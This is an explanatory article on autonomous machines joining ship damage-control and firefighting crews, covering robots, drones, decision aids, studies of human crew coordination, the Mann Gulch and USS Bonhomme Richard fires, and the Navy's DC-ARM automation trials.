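# Autonomous agents in damage-control and firefighting teams: roles, trust, authority and safety

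## Damage control, firefighting and the machines now joining the crews

Damage control is the work of containing fire, flooding and other damage aboard a ship. Firefighting ashore has much the same aims, but the crews come from outside to a building or hillside they may never have seen. In both, small teams go into heat and smoke where the people directing them cannot see them, and the work depends on settled roles, short reports and a chain of command that everyone knows. Pumps, sprinklers and alarms have long helped these crews. Some newer machines are autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out some of their own actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. An example is a drone that picks its own route to a column of smoke. Many of the "firefighting robots" in the news are instead teleoperated, meaning that a person controls their movements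 from a distance.

### Aboard ship

In the US Navy, whose organisation serves as the model here, an officer called the damage control assistant directs damage control across the ship from a central station. Groups of sailors called repair parties fight fire and flooding, each in its own part of the ship. A small ship may have one repair party and a large ship as many as eight, each led by an officer or a senior petty officer. When the ship is not at battle stations, a smaller fire party answers alarms and contains a fire until the repair parties can man their stations.

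The central station learns of damage largely through investigators, sailors in breathing apparatus who search assigned areas in pairs. They look for signs subtler than open flame, such as a warm bulkhead (a ship's wall), a wisp of smoke or a drop in pressure. The Navy trains them to be thorough and cautious, to report clearly and quickly, and then to check again, because a compartment that was cool ten minutes ago may have heated up. Ships have sunk because investigators neglected one of these rules.

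The repair party next sets a fire boundary, a ring of closed and watched compartments around the fire. Steel conducts heat, so a fire in one compartment can ignite paint, cable or stores on the other side of any of its six faces. People posted in the surrounding spaces shut doors, hatches and ventilation, move away anything that can burn and cool the hot steel with water. Crews also set boundaries against smoke and flooding, and they have to account for the weight of their own hose water, which can make the ship list. The US Navy drills crews in this work against time standards.

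Reports go up from the investigators and the scene leader, who alone may wear a marked red helmet, to the repair party's station and then to the central station. Staff there plot the damage, the boundaries and the state of the power supply, and tell the captain what the ship can still do. Orders come down the same path, but repair parties train to act independently. The central station steps in mainly when work stalls, the damage is beyond the party's means, or the party asks for advice or is doing the wrong thing. Any machine that joins the crew joins an organisation designed to keep working after losing some of its parts. For example, one repair party keeps a duplicate set of plots so that it can take over if the central station is knocked out.

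### Ashore

The incident commander is the officer in charge of everyone working at a fire or other emergency ashore. The first officer to arrive usually takes the role and later hands it to a more senior one. As more crews arrive, the commander splits the scene to limit the span of control, which is the number of people or crews who report directly to one supervisor. The usual range is three to seven, with five as the common target, because an officer listening to ten people on the radio will miss some messages. American departments call a geographical part of the scene, such as one floor or one side of the building, a division, and they assign crews with a single function, such as search or ventilation, to a group. British brigades use the term sectors.

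An officer at the entrance must also keep track of who is inside, recording each firefighter's name, time of entry and air supply on a tag board or screen. The commander calls for a head count at intervals and after any sudden change, such as a collapse or an order to withdraw. Software already does part of this job. *FAR*, a 2025 paper by Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging from a German technical university, mentions that their group maintains apps that monitor firefighters on breathing apparatus and look up hydrants and hazardous materials, and that all fire brigades in Saxony and Thuringia have them.

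A fire brigade can pull everyone out and let the building burn, an option a ship's crew seldom has. Much of the current use of robots ashore begins once firefighters have withdrawn.

### The machines, by what they decide

The table sorts the machines by the decisions they make without a person, because a machine's size and sophistication are poor guides to its autonomy.

| Machine | What it decides for itself | Standing in late 2026 |
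|---|---|---|
| Fixed systems: water mist, self-closing valves | When to make one preset response to a sensor reading | Water mist is ordinary ship's equipment; the evidence on self-closing valves comes mostly from naval trials |
| Teleoperated robots | Little or nothing; an operator steers and aims | In service in some large fire departments |
| Drones and vehicles with some autonomy | Route, identification of a fire, sometimes when to drop water | Trials and demonstrations |
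| Decision aids for commanders | Which facts and options to put in front of a person | Simple apps in service; systems that propose tactics at the stage of demonstration or concept |
| Language-model agents | Which steps to take towards a goal stated in ordinary words | Concept |

A water-mist system fills a compartment with fine droplets that absorb heat as they turn to steam. A self-closing valve measures pressure or flow in the firefighting water pipes and shuts when the reading indicates a rupture, so that the rest of the system keeps its supply. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by an expert committee advising the US military, describes autonomy in terms of whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. On that reading, a spacecraft that enters safe mode unprompted has high autonomy for that one action. So does the valve, although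 neither it nor the mist system is intelligent in any interesting sense. A far more sophisticated program that is only allowed to advise has less autonomy.

The Los Angeles Fire Department's best-known robot, the Thermite RS3, has hardly any autonomy. An operator drives it with a controller and a video feed. LAFD (2020) introduced the tracked vehicle, which can throw 2,500 gallons of water a minute (about 9,500 litres), as the first robotic firefighting vehicle in the United States. On its first day in service, the department used it at a fire where commanders had ordered crews out of the buildings after three hours, and the robot then pushed in through the doors. Route Fifty (2020), a news outlet for state and local government, reported that the operator can be up to 500 metres away. It quoted a fire captain as saying that where walls or roofs may fall and nobody inside needs rescue, "we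 don't want to put our firefighters in harm's way."

The Los Angeles Fire Department's reasons for using robots have barely changed in six years. Firehouse's *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the department sent a robot into a culvert, where debris was burning 154 feet from the entrance, to keep crews out of the toxic smoke. In June a robot worked on flare-ups at a cold-storage warehouse in Boyle Heights, alongside heavy-lift helicopters, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Heavy-lift helicopters, firefighting robot aid battle at cold storage facility* (2026). Richard Diede, a captain in the department, writes in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the technology's greatest value is in removing crews from exposures they might not survive while still fighting the fire. That is a strong reason to use a robot, even one with no autonomy.

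Petrillo notes in *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations* that New York's fire department has two Spots, four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics, one with cameras and a sensor and the other with an arm. Spot is slightly further along the scale because it can find its own footing on stairs while a person tells it where to go.

Vehicles that choose their own route are at the demonstration stage. At Camp Pendleton in California, the state fire agency CAL FIRE and the company Overland AI ran two software-driven off-road vehicles to carry supplies and test fire suppression, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *CAL FIRE and Overland AI test ground vehicles for wildfire response* (2026).

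The hardest public test so far took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026, in the finals of a wildfire competition run by the XPRIZE Foundation, which awards cash prizes for solving set problems. The journalist Omar Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, watched the trials and describes the task. During an eight-hour watch over 1,000 square kilometres, each system had ten minutes to find and put out a controlled burn, and it had to leave decoy barbecues and campfires alone. Volunteers stood by to extinguish whatever the machines missed. Each of the three finalists that reached testing chained several machines together, and XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) sets out how:

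- Dryad Networks, from Germany, spread solar-powered gas sensors through the forest to catch a fire while it smouldered. One drone then checked the spot in infrared and another carried the suppressant.
- AURA Foresight put cameras on boom lifts, estimated a fire's position from several lines of sight, sent a drone with a thermal camera to rule out decoys, and dispatched a group of commercially available drones to attack it.
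- Anduril, a US defence company, combined a heat-sensing tower with patrolling aircraft. Its software merged their data and assigned the nearest drone to drop balls of retardant.

Anduril's system missed its first two test fires, and with less than two hours left the company chose to risk a third. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reported that all three teams eventually met the detection part of the challenge and that two got suppressant to a fire. None put a fire out within the time limit, and the grand prize, which XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* gave as $3.5 million, went unclaimed.

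Autonomous detection of small wildfires works some of the time, but autonomous extinction did not work at the required speed. Limited payload is part of the difficulty. XPRIZE acknowledges that a drone can extinguish a fire in its first minutes but not an established one. One heavy-lift drone now on show in California carries 15 kilograms, according to Caltech's *Technology Platform*. That weight of water is about a tenth of a second's flow from the RS3. The Alaskan results also come from open country with no crew present, so they provide little evidence of how a machine would perform in a smoke-filled passageway with people around it.

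That drone is part of a demonstration of mITRAR, a decision aid that the California Institute of Technology is developing for fire commanders. The developers are still gathering advice from firefighters, according to Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026). The system collects readings from whatever sensors an agency owns, predicts local wind and the fire's progress, and offers the commander several possible responses. A commander who asks for the reasoning behind a suggestion might learn that two engines are low on water and no helicopter is free. The software also runs on devices in the field, so they can keep working if the mobile network fails.

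At a trial for invited fire agencies in San Bernardino on 21 May 2026, a sensor detected smoke from several feet away and a scout drone flew out to look. mITRAR then listed options, and a person chose to send the heavy-lift drone, which dropped its water on the target. Caltech describes the trial as a controlled demonstration and reports the opinions of those present, but no measurements of whether commanders decided faster or better. One attendee, a chief deputy from Los Angeles County, thought constantly updated predictions would have helped in the Eaton Fire of January 2025, when high winds kept aircraft from reporting the fire's progress. That's a fair point, though such winds would also be hard on a scout drone.

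mITRAR's developers plan for an alert to launch the scout without anyone's approval. The system would then advise the commander, who would choose the response.

Language-model agents are the newest of these machines and the least tested. They are programs built on the kind of model behind chatbots, and they can take a goal in ordinary words, consult other software and issue messages without a person prompting each step. mITRAR's spoken questions and answers resemble the output of such an agent, but Caltech does not say that a language model produces them. The assistant that Schrön and colleagues propose would go further by listening to radio traffic and the commander's own conversations, ranking the hazards and recommending a tactic. In their example, a commander wants to catch a chemical leak in a basin, and the assistant suggests sealing the tank instead. When the commander objects that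 there is nothing to seal it with, the assistant replies that one of the engines carries wooden wedges. Schrön and colleagues insist that the assistant should advise but never decide, and they had not yet built a prototype when they published.

### When a machine counts as part of the team

A human-autonomy team has at least one person and one autonomous agent, who have distinct roles and depend on each other to finish a task. The National Academies committee similarly requires that members depend on one another and that an artificial member have some autonomy in carrying out its part. A soldier may rely heavily on a map or a helmet, but neither is a teammate. Several people who each send information separately to a superior and wait for orders are not a team either.

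By this test, the RS3 is a tool that its operator uses. The Alaskan systems had autonomy but no human partner during the ten critical minutes. A commander who waits for a self-launching scout drone before committing an engine company is in a human-autonomy team, and this is the kind of arrangement that raises the questions about safety.

Some researchers would drop the word "team". The committee cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that the word encourages people to expect a colleague and that terms like "supertool" make it clear that the machine serves people. The committee answers that the metaphor directs designers to what good teammates do, such as backing each other up, and doesn't imply equal ability or authority. It adds that a search dog or a drone can be a valuable part of a rescue without searching the way a person does. That is true, but it gives some support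 to Shneiderman's view, because a crew may assume that a report from a dog or drone means the same as one from a person.

### A drone reports a room clear

Suppose a small drone flies into a smoky room, scans it with a thermal camera and reports "room clear". The report means that the camera showed no warm shape of the right size, whereas a firefighter who used the same words would mean that someone had swept the floor by hand, felt behind the door and checked under the bed.

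Role clarity means that each member knows what they must do, what the others will do, and who takes over if someone can't do their part. Here the crew needs to know whether the drone's pass replaces the first quick search or only shows which room to search first, and who goes in if the drone loses its signal halfway down the corridor. A room will go unsearched if the search crew thinks the drone has already searched it and the drone's operator thinks the crew will follow.

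Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust an agent and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is acting on what an agent says or does without checking it. A hypothetical search shows why calibration is difficult. Suppose the drone scans 100 rooms, five of which hold one person each, and it misses one person but raises no false alarms. It reports 96 rooms clear and is right about 95 of them, or 99 per cent, yet it has missed one person in five. A crew that judges the drone by how often its "clear" reports are correct will trust it far too much. Hot or thick smoke could also make the miss rate worse without changing the wording of the report.

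Authority is the recognised right to order, approve, stop or overrule an action. Someone has to strike the room off the search list, and someone may want it searched again. If the drone's report automatically updates the commander's screen and the search crew moves on, the drone has in effect ended the search of that room, whether or not anyone meant to give it that right.

To say that such a drone "erodes safety" is to claim that outcomes get worse than they would have been without it. Four of them can be counted:

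- injuries and deaths, among crews and among the people they came for, per fire or per hour of exposure;
- fire spread, as the number of rooms or compartments lost beyond the first, or aboard ship whether the fire crossed its boundary;
- time to contain, from the alarm until the fire stops growing;
- people unaccounted for, both how many and for how many minutes.

These measures can move in opposite directions. A drone might halve the time it takes to search a floor but leave more people behind, and an average of containment times would not show that. Real incidents are hard to compare fairly because departments send their robots to the fires they consider too dangerous for people, so a robot may have done its job even when the building was lost. It is fairer to give similar crews the same fire with and without the agent, which in practice means using drills and simulators. Serious injuries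 are too rare in those settings to compare, so the useful measures are search and containment times, fire spread and the number of people missed.

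## How human crews coordinate under time pressure, and how coordination fails

Fire crews do much of their coordinating without talking, partly because radios make talking difficult. On most firegrounds everyone shares one channel, and a handset cannot send and receive at once, so when two people speak at the same time neither gets through. Listening also takes attention away from the fire. Researchers call these burdens "communication overhead", and they call the ability to cooperate with little communication "implicit coordination".

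### Acting together with little talk

The computer scientists Zachary Toups and Andruid Kerne published a study of implicit coordination among firefighters in 2007 and later built a training game from it. *Emergent Team Coordination*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes the fieldwork behind the game. The researchers gathered accounts from expert firefighters, watched trainees fight live fires at Brayton Field in Texas, one of the world's largest fire-training sites, and took part in an incident management course. Fieldwork of this kind can show what methods crews use, but not how often those methods fail.

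One way crews coordinate is by learning each other's basic jobs. According to *The Team Coordination Game* (Toups, Kerne and Hamilton, 2011), this helps give a crew a shared mental model. Each member has much the same picture of how the work goes and can predict what the others will do next. A pump operator who has held a nozzle knows roughly when the hose team will want more pressure. The training also lets firefighters fill in for each other. If the firefighter on the nozzle collapses, the next one along the hose can take it without waiting for instructions.

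Crews also watch and listen to one another. They prefer to talk face to face, where gestures help and a misunderstanding is easy to clear up. When they are apart, they also learn from background noise on the radio. For example, a low-air alarm behind a colleague's voice suggests the colleague will soon have to come out.

The coordination that still requires speech consists mostly of short reports. For example, a firefighter feels heat coming from a wall, combines that with what they know of the building, and radios a brief description, which the incident commander marks on a map. Neither has direct access to the other's information, so each depends on the other to pass on what matters. Good reports arrive before anyone asks for them, and researchers measure this with the anticipation ratio, the number of reports a person makes divided by the number of requests they make. Someone who gives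 twelve reports and makes four requests during a drill scores 3. The ratio is easy to calculate but crude, since someone who constantly made useless reports would also score well.

In the training game, one player, the coordinator, viewed a map while the others searched the ground for hidden objects. In early versions the coordinator could see enough to run the whole team, and the other players followed orders and hardly spoke. To fix this, Toups and colleagues changed the game so that the searchers knew things the coordinator didn't and had to collect some objects together. The players were not firefighters, and the designers noticed the problem while developing the game, not in a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests that people may stop reporting when they think the person in charge can already see everything.

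NRFSN, a fire-science network in the northern Rockies, summarises a project that observed wildland firefighters' live and simulated radio conversations and concluded that training vastly oversimplifies them.

### How a fire commander decides

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied how experienced fire officers choose a course of action when they have seconds to do it. They interviewed 26 officers about 32 incidents, most of them fires and all chosen because they were hard or unusual. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. In interviews of about two hours, each officer first described the incident from start to finish. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked how the officer had decided what to do at each point where another action was possible. The interviews produced 156 of these decision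 points.

In 127 of 156 decisions, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew at once what to do. The officer compared options in 18 and had to invent one in the other 11. Almost four-fifths of the decisions took less than a minute, and many officers didn't think they had been making decisions at all.

The researchers built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In this model, the commander uses what they see, their goals and their sense of what is causing the situation to match the fire to a type they know. They associate that type with a usual response and expect events to unfold in a certain way. If there is time, they imagine carrying out the response, and if it goes wrong, they adjust it or replace it with the next one that comes to mind. They consider options one at a time and rarely compare them.

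The expectations can matter as much as the response. In one case an officer led a crew into a burning house and found what looked like the main fire at the back. Spraying it with water had little effect, and the room was very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the fire's response to water together didn't fit an ordinary house fire. His crew couldn't have known the reason for the order either, and they survived because they followed it immediately.

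Taking the first option that seems workable can mean missing a better one. Another officer had to secure a woman hanging from the supports of a motorway sign. In less than a minute he considered and rejected two standard pieces of rescue gear and a variation on one of them, then chose a belt that firefighters use on ladders. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked.

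The numbers call for some caution because they rely on officers' memories and because the researchers inferred many of the decision points themselves, sometimes by suggesting an alternative the officer had never considered. The researchers also did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. However, the interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted another description only when they found none, which should have biased the results against their main finding. The study did not try to establish whether the decisions were right.

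Recognition also depends on having seen something similar before. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain. Several departments attended, none had fought anything like it, and at first nobody was clearly in command. Officers made only 10 of 22 decisions by recognition, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They discussed the other 12 in groups, sometimes for hours.

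### A hierarchy that changes shape

Several crews working together need some structure beyond shared experience. In *The Incident Command System* (2001), Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts drew on interviews, observation and documents to examine how one large fire department used this system of commanders, divisions and groups. The system is formally a strict hierarchy with job descriptions and rules. Bigley and Roberts argue that it copes with volatile incidents because people can rearrange the hierarchy quickly while everyone still understands it.

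Crews can reorganise during an incident in four ways. They can add posts only as the work requires them. People can switch roles, so a captain who has been running a search may take charge of water supply, and crews can remove posts that are no longer needed. Authority over a particular decision can move to whoever knows most about it, even if that person is junior, without changing anyone's formal rank. When a plan is failing, the commander can pull everyone back and reorganise around a different one.

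Crews may also improvise, for example by finding their own way to ventilate a roof, but they must tell the commander and must not work against what another team is doing. The commander therefore spends much of their effort keeping everyone's understanding of the incident up to date and connected to everyone else's.

Bigley and Roberts give a persuasive account of how a formal organisation can be flexible, but they studied only one department and did not compare its results with those of departments organised differently. The flexibility also depends on people knowing the standard roles well enough to be reassigned with a few words.

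### Mann Gulch, 1949

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed near a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. Their radio broke when its parachute failed to open. A local fire guard joined them. Less than two hours after the jump, the fire overran the crew, and thirteen of the sixteen men died.

The best-known explanation of the Mann Gulch fire disaster is organisational psychologist Karl Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), which argues that the crew's roles and its understanding of the fire broke down together, each making the other worse. The men expected a routine fire that they would control by ten the next morning, which made the early warning signs easy to explain away. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, went ahead to find the guard and left his deputy leading the crew. By the time Dodge was back in front, the fire had crossed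 the gulch below them. He turned the men uphill and then told them to drop their tools. Weick thinks this order was more unsettling than it sounds, because a firefighter without his tools is no longer clearly a firefighter with a job to do.

Dodge then lit a second fire in the grass ahead and called the men to lie down with him in its ashes, where nothing would be left for the main fire to burn. No one joined him. According to Weick, the crew had by then broken down into frightened individuals without a leader, who had nobody to help them make sense of a strange order. Dodge survived, as did two men who ran and reached the ridge.

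Weick's remedies include a "virtual role system", in which each member keeps every crew role in mind and can take over any that becomes vacant. This goes further than ordinary cross-training because it includes the leader's role.

There are good reasons to doubt parts of this reading. Weick reinterpreted Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992) and did no fieldwork. Maclean had pieced the story together decades after the event from records, the landscape and survivors' memories. Nobody knows how most of the dead men understood Dodge's order, or whether all of them heard it.

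The fire's speed may also explain more of the deaths than the crew's organisation does. Richard Rothermel's reconstruction of the fire, *Mann Gulch Fire: A Race That Couldn't Be Won* (1993), concludes that it moved up the slope too fast to outrun. Even a well-ordered crew running for the ridge would have been caught. Weick's defenders can reply that the ashes of the foreman's escape fire offered a way out that didn't require speed. But the Forest Service had not taught its crews to light escape fires, so men who saw their foreman starting one had a sensible reason to keep running. An hour's lesson on escape fires before the season might have saved more lives than a stronger role structure.

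Weick therefore explains why the order failed more convincingly than why the men died. The officer who felt the floor was wrong also gave an order his crew could not have understood, but he was asking them to leave a burning building, which firefighters practise. Dodge asked his men to do something unlike anything they had seen, and he had no time to explain it.

### USS Bonhomme Richard, 2020

The fire that destroyed USS *Bonhomme Richard*, a US amphibious assault ship, began on a Sunday morning in July 2020 while the ship lay at a San Diego pier, 19 months into a refit. It burned for more than four days. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) attributes the fire to arson, but a court acquitted the sailor charged with setting it, as doc.surf's *USS Bonhomme Richard (LHD 6)* records. The investigators focused on why nobody put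 the fire out. They interviewed more than 375 people, but a parallel criminal inquiry kept them from the most important witnesses for months, and memories of the first minutes had faded.

About 138 of the crew of more than 1,000 were aboard, and the duty officer in charge was on his first day in that post. Sailors saw smoke rising from a lower vehicle deck between about 8:05 and 8:15, but at least ten minutes passed before the whole ship heard an alarm. The officer at the gangway first wanted someone to check, because a diesel generator starting up could have produced the smoke, and several sailors said their training required them to see a fire before announcing it. When he asked the central station to raise the alarm, the watchkeeper there announced it over loudspeakers set to leave out part of the ship. The gangway officer heard nothing, rang again, and then made the announcement himself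 at 8:20.

Staff in the central station kept making announcements without ever checking whether anyone could hear them. Only two of the sailors interviewed had heard them. The duty section had few radios and relied mainly on personal mobile phones.

Help arrived quickly, but much of it was wasted. Two neighbouring destroyers sent 19 sailors, but the duty officer told them to stand by and nobody ever gave them a job. The base's fire department reached the pier at 8:29 and went to a side door, which turned out to be the best way in. Sailors redirected its crews to an aircraft lift further along, so they had to drag hoses across the hangar and down two ramps. When San Diego's city fire department arrived at 9:00, the base's commander said he did not know where the fire was, because the several sailors who knew by then hadn't told him.

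Under one fairly clear Navy instruction, the ship's captain commands the fight inside the hull, with a senior fire chief in support. In practice, the sailors, base firefighters and city firefighters had no common commander. Many sailors believed that the base firefighters had taken over, and at 9:30 someone wrote this in the engineering log. But no one aboard was directing the base firefighters, who worked independently. Their commander and the city's shared a command post, but each controlled only his own crews, and they believed their radios could not connect. One of them suggested pairing up the teams, but this never happened. At about 9:31 a city team met a base team in the smoky hangar, and the base officer ordered the city team out. By contrast, fire departments from three neighbouring cities joined San Diego's command without trouble. Their radios were compatible and they regularly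 worked together.

At 9:44 someone on the pier pressed the emergency buttons that cut power to the after part of the ship. The duty officer, who thought the fire was electrical, recalled telling an engineer to cut the power, but the engineer did not remember the order. The investigators never found out who pressed the buttons. The power cut stopped the ship's only two working fire pumps. More than 25 minutes later, sailors on the pier planned, with the captain's approval, to go back in and turn on the foam sprinklers. The two sailors who came up with the plan did not know that the pumps feeding the sprinklers had lost power.

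Water first reached burning material at 9:51, an hour and a half after the alarm, in a secondary fire on the deck above. No one put water on the original fire that day.

The decision to evacuate the ship went well. Shortly after 10:30, officers from different departments noticed that the smoke had turned heavy and black with a yellow tinge and that the ship was drawing it back in. They recognised the signs of a coming explosion and ordered everyone off. The last firefighters had been out for about 90 seconds when the blast came. This is the kind of recognition that Klein and colleagues describe. The departments had failed to coordinate almost anything else, but their officers had all learned the same warning signs in smoke.

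Poor coordination was only part of the problem. In 14 consecutive drills, the crew had failed to get water or foam onto a simulated fire in time. On the morning of the fire, 87 per cent of the ship's fire stations were out of use for maintenance. One hose team found an empty rack, then a spare hose with its fitting cut off. Even perfect coordination would have left the ship short of hoses. But the base firefighters brought their own, and by the Navy's calculation they took 35 minutes to get one to the deck where the fire started, longer than such a fire needs to spread beyond its compartment.

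Command improved during a fire on a U.S. Navy ship under repair. The Navy credits the admiral of an expeditionary strike group, who had no assigned part in fighting the fire, with stepping in and putting together a makeshift organisation that could coordinate the effort. Responsibility for command was disputed, however. Defense News quotes another admiral, Richard Brown, as saying that he asked Vice Admiral Scott Conn to formally set up a new command structure and that Conn refused because the ship was in maintenance. The Navy's spokesman answered that two relevant policies "were not fully consistent" but that they gave responsibility to a different chain of command from Conn's. Conn later led the investigation, which is relevant to how much weight its conclusions about senior commanders deserve.

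### Crews that saved their ships

*Case Studies in Damage Control* (Middaugh and Pitrof, 2025), a volume from the Naval History and Heritage Command, includes cases in which crews saved their ships. In May 1942, at the Battle of the Coral Sea, a bomb went through the decks of the aircraft carrier *Yorktown*, started several fires and killed or injured 66 people. Lieutenant Milton Ricketts led one of the repair parties, and his Medal of Honor citation records that the explosion killed, wounded or stunned all his men. An officer would normally have directed the firefighting, but Ricketts, mortally wounded, opened a valve, ran out part of a hose and turned it on the fire himself before he died. Similar efforts across the ship kept *Yorktown* able to reach Pearl Harbor, where repairs finished just in time for the Battle of Midway. The volume also credits a well-trained and determined crew with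 keeping the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* afloat after it struck a mine in 1988.

Circumstances also help explain why these crews did better. They were at sea, with a full company aboard and their own officers in command, whereas *Bonhomme Richard* had a weekend duty section and a stream of outsiders. According to the volume's foreword, the Navy has not lost a warship to combat damage in 75 years. Over a much shorter period, it lost two vessels to fires during maintenance, the submarine *Miami* and *Bonhomme Richard*. The U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review* (2021) examined 15 fires and serious lapses in fire safety between 2008 and 2020. Eleven occurred outside normal working hours and only two during normal operations at sea. The review found that training prepares crews adequately for fires at sea but leaves them unready for fires in port, and that too little joint training had led to dysfunctional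 command.

How a crew coordinates depends partly on its circumstances. People who coordinate almost silently in one setting may need to say everything explicitly in another, particularly when someone new has joined.

### What the work demands of a teammate

These studies and incidents point to five things that a crew needs from any member, human or machine:

- Be locatable. *Bonhomme Richard*'s damage control assistant went below alone after the evacuation had begun, and lost his bearings in black smoke on the way out. He said he had told the captain, who did not recall it.
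- Report unasked, even when the sign is ambiguous. The first sailor to notice a haze over the vehicle deck smelled no smoke and went back to her quarters.
- Predict what others will need. City firefighters had to stop passers-by on the pier to ask for a plan of the ship. A plan eventually came from another vessel.
- Accept a changed role. This may mean taking over from a leader who is down, as Ricketts's men would have had to do, or giving up a task halfway through because the commander needs something else.
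- Hand over cleanly. The person leaving says what they have done, what remains and who now has the job, and the person taking over confirms it. Until that happens, the job still belongs to the person leaving.

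## Replacing crew with automation: ship trials and simulation

In the late 1990s the US Navy wanted to run its ships with smaller crews, mainly to save money. Damage control takes many people, so the Office of Naval Research funded a programme called Damage Control – Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM), with the goal of cutting damage-control crews by 85 per cent. The trials took place on the ex-USS *Shadwell*, a retired landing ship in Mobile, Alabama, where the Navy lights real fires in compartments arranged like a modern destroyer's. In 1998 sailors fought the fires with existing ship equipment. In 2000 they operated new equipment by remote control, and in 2001 much of it ran automatically.

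### 1998: a smaller crew with the same equipment

*Results of 1998 DC-ARM/ISFE Demonstration Tests* (Williams, Tatem and colleagues, 2000) describes the first round of tests. The Navy's staffing document for the destroyer assigned 110 people to damage control, and the researchers proposed 70. Nearly all of the cut came from reorganising people, while a computer network and portable radios reduced the number needed by only about three. The plan replaced the 32-person repair party that dealt with engine-room fires, one of three repair parties on the ship, with a rapid response team of 13 and a team of six engineers. The researchers reasoned that severe engine-room fires had become rarer since gas turbines and diesels replaced steam plants, and that built-in extinguishing systems had reduced the need to send people in.

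The Navy had no numerical standard for effective damage control, so the researchers wrote one. For a wartime fire, such as one started by a missile, the crew had 9 minutes to set the vertical boundary, mainly by getting people with hoses to the deck above, 8 minutes to isolate a break in the fire main, the pipe network that feeds the hoses, and 33 minutes to put the fire out. For a smaller peacetime fire, the limits were 14, 9 and 15 minutes.

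The 9-minute limit reflects how fast fire spreads through a steel ship. According to *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* (Williams, Farley and colleagues, 2003), a compartment can reach flashover, when nearly everything in it ignites at once, within 5 minutes. Burnable material touching the deck above can catch fire within another 5 minutes, and material touching the other side of a shared wall within another 9. The compartment above may therefore be alight after 10 minutes and the one alongside after 14. The programme's standards allowed 9 minutes to protect the compartment above and 13 to protect the one alongside.

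The 1998 crews often missed these limits. In the wartime tests, they took between 7 and 41 minutes to set the vertical boundary and between 4 and 22 minutes to isolate a broken main, and the slowest took 62 minutes to put the fire out. The delays came from slow investigation, poor communication, confusion about which hydrants had water, and leaders who lost sight of the whole situation. Crews were not short of people, since at least one team was always standing by, and teams that reached a fire usually put it out within a few minutes. Some of the crew reductions also went too far. The researchers ran the early tests without a repair party leader and one test without a scene leader, and restored both posts when command and communication suffered.

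Only 30 sailors took part, enough for a full rapid response team and two partly staffed repair parties. The tests also left out some of the damage a real missile would do. The researchers used analysis to account for both limitations, drawing partly on trials at sea. In those trials, the slowest crews on a destroyer with its full traditional organisation needed 27 minutes before they could report that boundaries were in place, and 24 minutes to isolate a broken main. The researchers concluded that 70 people with better procedures could do as well as 110.

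That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the larger crew was itself too slow and the evidence that the smaller crew matched it was partly calculated. The researchers also found that damage control as the Navy then practised it would generally fail to contain the initial damage from a moderately severe hit, however many people took part.

### 2001: how the automatic system worked

In 2000, remote control made the work faster, but each system needed an operator, and the damage control assistant had too much information to handle. For 2001, the researchers gave more of the work to a supervisory control system, a central computer that read the ship's sensors, ran some of the equipment and advised the crew. The system responded to a simulated missile hit in four steps.

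1. **Finding the damage.** The computer sorted the sensors in each compartment into normal, abnormal and dead. It treated adjoining compartments with abnormal or dead sensors as the area the missile had hit, so the loss of data was itself a clue.
2. **Containing the fire.** It armed the water-mist nozzles in the surrounding compartments. Once the air in one of them reached 60°C, the nozzles sprayed for about a third of each cycle, which saved water and kept the air clearer. If the computer detected a medium or large fire, it could switch to continuous spray until the compartment cooled to 50°C or someone at the scene asked it to stop.
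3. **Saving the water supply.** It found breaks in the fire main and closed the valves on either side.
4. **Advising the crew.** It recommended where to post people with hoses, when to clear smoke from the passageways and where to attack the fire. The damage control assistant decided whether to act on this advice and could override the automatic steps.

Eight of the 17 valves in the test area had their own pressure sensors and processors. Each of these valves could act alone by estimating the resistance to the flow of water, since unusually low resistance suggests a broken pipe. In the 2001 tests, the central computer normally made the decision by comparing flows across the whole pipe network, which was quicker, and the valves' own logic served as a backup. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured the difference between the two methods well. The difference matters because a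 valve that decides for itself could still work after the ship had lost its computer network. The test scenario assumed that the network would survive or repair itself.

The table compares the wartime results with the standards used in the final report.

| Task | Standard | 1998, existing equipment | 2001, automatic where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the damaged area | 9 min | 18 min | 5 to 21 s |
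| Set the boundary above the fire | 9 min | 19 min 23 s | 25 s, with mist |
| Set the boundaries alongside | 13 min | 13 min, but not held in every test | 25 s with mist; 4 min 48 s by people where there was none |
| Isolate a break in the fire main | 9 min (8 in 1998) | 13 min 15 s | 1 min 22 s |
| Put out fires in the damaged area | 33 min | 62 min 30 s | 37 min 10 s |

Automation helped most with tasks that no longer required sending anyone to do them. Putting out the main fire still required people to cool it from above, cut past jammed doors and enter with a hose. It remained the only task in the table that missed its standard.

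Automation accounted for only part of the improvement, because the crews also used new procedures. The researchers never ran the 2001 scenario without the automatic systems for comparison, and there were only four wartime tests. Still, the 2001 scenario was harder than the 1998 one, with damage across three decks, and procedural changes alone could not have put a sailor with a hose above a fire in 25 seconds.

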